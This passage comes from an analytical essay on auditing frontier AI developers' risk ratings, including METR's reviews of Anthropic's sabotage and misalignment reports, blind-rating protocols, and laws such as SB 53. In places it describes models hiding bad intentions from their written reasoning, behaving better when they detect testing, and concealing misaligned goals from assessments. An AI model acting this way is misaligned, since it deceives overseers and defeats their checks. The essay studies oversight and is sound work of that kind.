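Scores are comparable only if developers answer the same questions. A company that makes weak models could earn an almost perfect score by publishing "not reached" every time, with a 1% probability that the threshold has been reached. Someone also has to pay for and staff the tests. METR reports that the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

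The method works poorly for the catastrophes themselves. If no epidemic occurs in a year, a forecaster who said 0.3% gets 0.000009 and one who said 1.5% gets 0.000225. Both are close to the perfect score of zero, and a forecaster who said 0% would beat them both in every year without an epidemic.

### Where expert forecasts missed

The wording of forecasting questions about biological risk shows how hard it is to test a specific label. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether human bioengineering will cause a major biological event before 2030. The question excludes outbreaks of organisms that already exist in the same form outside laboratories, so an attack that used AI to copy a natural virus wouldn't count, even though OpenAI's High threshold is about known threats.

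The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic question has the opposite problem, because it counts any large enough human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident that had nothing to do with AI. The institute asked more directly about AI-driven deaths in a survey in May and June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. That date is much too late to check a label given to a model today.

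Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. In the 2025 study, most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. But forecasters expected too much of AI in the physical trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

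| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People often overestimate the effect of an experiment, as *Forecasting Social Science* (Della Vigna and Vivalt, 2025) found in forecasts for 66 social science projects with known results. But in the two wrong forecasts about AI, experts underestimated how quickly models would pass tests and overestimated how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory. A developer that bases a biology rating mainly on test scores could easily make the second mistake.

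It isn't clear who should supply the probabilities. The superforecasters did better than the virologists on the trial, though the samples were small. They did worse than specialists on AI progress in an earlier tournament, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

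Forecasts about risk can also be hard to reconcile. In the 2025 study, the median expert said the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3 had reached that level, and its median forecast for 2028 was only 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels may have disagreed, or people may not revise their estimates as much as they say they will.

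After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 respondents to a second survey lowered their forecast of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk forecast fell to 0.2%. They also forecast the result of repeating the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, five successes is the only result inside that range, so the result of a repeat could easily fall outside it even if the forecasters are right about the models.

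## How to audit a status rating

An audit checks how the developer got from the evidence to the rating. It can start as soon as the developer assigns the rating, whereas events can take years to show whether the rating was right. METR has done something close to such an audit several times for Anthropic's ratings of catastrophic risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

| Review | What METR had to work with | Redactions | View of the risk label | View of the argument |
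|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | A few short technical passages | Agrees with "very low" | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages | Agrees with "very low but not negligible" | Two major disagreements |
| May 2026 | Report and other non-public material | None mentioned in METR's summary | Agrees with "very low" | Doesn't adequately support the conclusion |
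| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | None in the review, some examples in Anthropic's report | Agrees with "low" as a best guess | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Agrees with "low" | Thinks the models may have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't |

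For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the review's conclusion would depend on, such as that the company hadn't trained the model to hide an ability. One item concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still having them. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

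A second panel reading the original file would have missed this, because the mistake was in the file. METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees knew. It got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen the answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

METR judged the redactions separately. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons made sense, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether the hidden text affected any of the reviewers' disagreements. Other auditors could easily ask the same questions. METR was satisfied on the whole, and Anthropic followed its suggestion to add some public detail about what had been removed.

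The reviewers were less careful with their own labels, calling the sabotage risk "low" in their summary and "very low" in their conclusions. They may not have intended a distinction, but ten months later Anthropic's move from one of those labels to the other drew news coverage.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to look for harmful goals in a model. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, since the company relied mainly on a small survey of employees.

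METR still agreed with the label "very low but not negligible", but wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it wrote the report in February, so METR's agreement supports the label in March better than it supports Anthropic's original decision.

METR also rated each claim in Anthropic's argument, and these ratings are more informative than its overall verdict, which didn't change between October 2025 and March 2026. In October it fully agreed with 14 of 16 claims. In March it fully agreed with 9 of 15, mostly agreed with 5, and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. The two sets of claims weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but METR clearly had more doubts about the second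 argument.

Anthropic then revised its report, and METR moved one more claim to full agreement. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is good practice, because reviewing only the corrected version would make the developer's first attempt look better than it was.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic's employee survey had too few participants and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

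In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of the misalignment rating "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers accepted "low" mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. An outsider with only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

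METR's access then improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided company hardware and office space, and it has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic could still redact confidential evidence. It told METR that the redactions in November's assessment were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The reviewers knew far more about Anthropic than they had a month earlier, but readers had to trust them on much of it.

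METR agreed with Anthropic's risk labels five times in a row, but this is weaker support than it may seem. METR had read each label before it gave its own view, and it sometimes agreed for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. The reviews don't show which label METR would have chosen from the evidence alone.

### An audit in seven steps

An audit that treats the label as a measurement would have to find that out. It could go like this:

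1. Fix the rule and its version. The auditor writes down the exact threshold, the date it took effect, the comparison point for uplift, and the probability at which the label applies. If the developer never published some of these, it has to state them before anyone starts rating.
2. Check the evidence file. The auditor compares the developer's summary with the raw test records, looks for missing tests and asks for a checklist like METR's. The auditor, not the developer, chooses which employees to interview.
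3. Have raters label the file blind. At least five raters work separately, without the developer's conclusion or the names of the model and the company.
4. Add anchor cases, which are files with known answers, and mix them in with the real one.
5. Re-rate older models. The same raters also label at least one earlier model under the same rule, so that readers can tell a changed model from a changed rule.
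6. Record dissent. The auditor publishes how many raters chose each label, along with the minority's reasons.
7. Publish a change log. Every later change to the label, the rule or the evidence gets a date and a reason.

Blinding won't work perfectly, because anyone who follows cybersecurity would recognise Astra from a file that describes a 29-hour attack on a browser. The auditor can ask the raters afterwards which model they thought they were rating and publish how many were right. If most were right, readers should treat the ratings as unblinded.

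Agreement between raters can't reveal an error that they all share, so the anchor cases are essential. An auditor might use three of them:

- A model that has already demonstrated the ability under realistic conditions. The right label is "reached".
- A model from several years ago that fails even the easy tests. The right label is "not reached".
- A capable model that refused most of the test questions because the testers left its safeguards on. The right answer is that the file can't support "not reached".

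The third case tests whether the panel mistakes a refusal for an inability. If all five raters label the model in that case "not reached", their unanimous rating of the real model is very weak evidence of what it can do.

The raters also depend on whoever compiled the file. The panels of AI judges in the AgentStripes study agreed on an agent's level much less often when most of the files were new. An auditor with enough money should therefore have a second team compile its own file from the raw records. If the two files lead to different labels, the cause may be what the teams selected rather than how the raters judged it.

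A change log entry can be very short. For Anthropic's biology rating of February 2026, it might read, "Corrected in August 2026 from 'very low but not negligible' to 'low', for the same models and period, because filters were off on contractor platforms."

### Structured elicitation

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a method of structured expert elicitation used in ecology and biosecurity, lets raters talk but keeps their answers separate. Discussion can reveal when raters disagree only because one of them misread the file, and separate answers can keep them from simply following the most senior person in the room.

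Suppose an auditor asks five raters for the probability that Heron, the imaginary model, can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Each rater first studies the file alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. The best estimate comes last because people who start with one tend to set the range too close to it.

A facilitator then shows the raters everyone's numbers without names. The raters discuss them to find out whether they are answering the same question and have noticed the same facts, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each rater privately gives three new numbers, and the facilitator averages the best estimates.

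| Best estimate | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 8% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| After discussion | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 29% |

Here, Rater 1 had overlooked a laboratory trial, and Rater 5 had assumed that "novice" included biology graduates. Correcting both mistakes roughly halves the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. The remaining 30 points are more likely to be a real difference of opinion. If the label "cannot rule out" applies above 25%, it is the panel's answer, and the auditor would add that two of the five raters ended up below the cut-off.

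Estimates can converge during discussion for a bad reason, such as deference to a famous expert, so the auditor should publish the estimates from before and after the discussion. If everyone moves towards one person's estimate and the notes give no new fact or argument to explain it, readers have reason to be suspicious. Averaging the estimates also seems safer than asking for a consensus, which didn't make medical ratings more reliable in the GRADE tests.

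Even if five raters follow the protocol well, their average rating will be unreliable if the file lacks evidence. Equal weights are a better default than giving more weight to raters who did well on the anchor cases, because with only three or four anchors, the weights would mostly reflect luck.

### How many cases an audit needs

Measuring agreement takes far more cases than most people would expect. Take the earlier pair of raters who agreed on 92 of 100 models but each chose "reached" only six times. A simple formula for the standard error of their kappa, which was 0.29, is

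SE ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / (1 − *e*)

where *p* (0.92) and *e* (0.887) are the observed and chance agreement, as before, and *n* is the number of models that both raters labelled. With 100 models, the standard error is about 0.24, nearly as large as kappa itself. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 580 models. A more exact formula allows for the fact that chance agreement is also an estimate, and gives 0.18 for 100 models and about 330 models for a standard error of 0.1. No developer has anything like that many frontier models.

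Much of the difficulty comes from how rare "reached" is. The denominator, 1 − *e*, is only 0.113, which magnifies every bit of noise in the raw agreement. An auditor who chooses the cases, so that about half of them deserve each label, needs far fewer. These figures use the simple formula:

| Cases that raters label "reached" | Raw agreement | Double ratings needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
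| 6% | 92% | About 580 |
| 50% | 92% | About 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 64 |

The 80% row is probably more realistic for a balanced set, because such a set would include more cases near the threshold, where raters disagree most. The result would describe how well raters can apply the rule to those cases. It wouldn't give their kappa for the models a developer rates in practice, most of which may be easy to classify.

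An auditor could find more cases by splitting each label into the claims that support it. Anthropic has already done this for misalignment in its August 2026 report, which divides the argument into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A rater might accept one of these two claims and reject the other.

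But 15 claims about one model aren't worth 15 separate models. A rater who distrusts the alignment tests will mark down every claim that depends on them. If *m* is the number of claims per model and *ρ* is how strongly ratings of the same model go together, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

effective *n* = total ratings / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten models with 15 claims each give 150 double ratings. If *ρ* is 0.3, these carry about as much information as 29 independent ones (150 / 5.2). That is still far more than ten, and the claims also show where the raters disagree. The auditor also has to collect ratings of the label itself, because raters who agree on most claims can choose different labels, as the AgentStripes panels did.

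The other way to get a larger sample is to create synthetic cases by changing one fact at a time in a real evidence file. In Heron's file, novices might get 1.2, 2 or 4 times as far with the model as without it, the testers might have tried hard or barely tried, and a laboratory trial might be present or missing. Combining these gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 files from one model, and 48 from four. Each change has a known direction, so the auditor can also check whether raters respond sensibly; for example, a panel that gives the same label at 1.2 and at 4 isn't using the novice result.

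Synthetic files could reveal a cut-off that the developer never published. If most of a company's own staff switch to "reached" somewhere between 2 and 4, readers learn roughly what "meaningful" help means at that company. But a synthetic file won't contain the unexplained results that sometimes appear in a real one, and raters may take less care over a model that doesn't exist.

An auditor with only one model and five raters shouldn't calculate kappa, because a statement such as "Four of the five raters chose High" contains all the information about agreement.

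### Reporting standards and legal duties

Raters can't do much with a file that leaves out how the tests worked. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, addresses this for chemical and biological tests. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow it should explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they got the model's best performance, what people scored on the same test, and how the results affected their decision. The designers provide a three-page template, which would reduce much of the extra work to filling in a form.

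This kind of reporting would spare readers some guesswork. For example, they would not have to assume that the spreads in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 were standard deviations. But STREAM improves only the evidence file, the second of the seven steps, so a developer could report every test perfectly and still apply a vague threshold however it liked.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires some outside scrutiny of developers that sign its safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they looked for a qualified evaluator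 and couldn't find one. The public may see only a summary of the report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

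SB 53 is more useful for tracking changes. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which creates a change log for the rules, though not for the labels. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must give their reasons where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could go back to the original evidence after an incident.

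The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed on 29 September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors a month before the standards exist. If those standards cover only whether a company followed its own procedures, a company could pass even if two of its teams interpreted the same threshold differently.

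Neither the EU code nor the California law requires a second group to choose the label independently. Companies that have to hire auditors anyway could add a blind rating to the contract at little extra cost.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private, but an auditor can publish the rule, the split between the raters and the results on the anchor cases without revealing it. Stating whether any redacted information was important to the conclusions also helps. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stating that none was important except where the report noted it.

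Some people, including some at METR, don't find that sufficient. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own conclusions, because otherwise nobody can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible, and notes that METR withheld the prompts it used in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

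Cotra also thinks that it is too early to focus on "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that evaluators should produce new evidence instead. This is a fair objection to an audit that ends in a pass or a fail, but a blind rating is still useful when a claim is vague, because it shows how vague the claim is. If ten competent people read the same file and split five to five over whether it shows "significant" help, the developer learns that it needs to rewrite its threshold.

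The rating step of an audit is relatively cheap. Five specialists working for five days at $2,000 a day each would cost $50,000. Finding out what a company has actually done is the expensive part. METR (2025) planned regular industry-wide risk assessments and sought about $5 million for each of its main workstreams in 2026. A new laboratory trial to check a biology rating would also cost far more than the rating step.

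Time is a harder constraint. METR's first review of Anthropic took about ten weeks. The review METR published on 5 November 2026 covered models as they stood on 15 July. Reviews this slow can't delay a dangerous release, but they can improve the next rating. If the developer assembled the evidence file during testing, a blind panel could work much faster and finish before the model's release.

The most serious doubts are about the auditors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the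 people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. AI companies also provide METR with model access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

It is hard to argue that METR's reviewers simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, because they told the company that one of its arguments was inadequate and that its models might have crossed a threshold it said they hadn't. But Gyges is right about the structure of the reviews, and even auditors of good character need secure access. In October 2026, Anthropic could have stopped a critical review from being published. After its first review, METR said that its methods wouldn't have been robust against a developer that tried to game them.

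A regulator or industry body could choose the auditor, and a contract could guarantee the auditor access for several years and bar the company from vetoing its conclusions. Social ties are harder to avoid, because many people who know enough to audit a frontier model have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Blinding helps a little, since raters find it harder to favour a company if they don't know whose file they are reading.

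Even independent auditors can miss the same dangers as the developer. Suppose a company's tests and an auditor's tests would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 9% of dangerous models get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If both fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, the figure stays at 30%, and the audit increases confidence without catching any more dangerous models.

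An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing raters with different backgrounds, such as a laboratory biologist, a security tester and a statistician, and by including tests that the developer didn't design. Anchor cases also help, but only for abilities that some model has already shown. For the first model with a new dangerous ability, the auditor won't have a real example of "reached" to show the raters.
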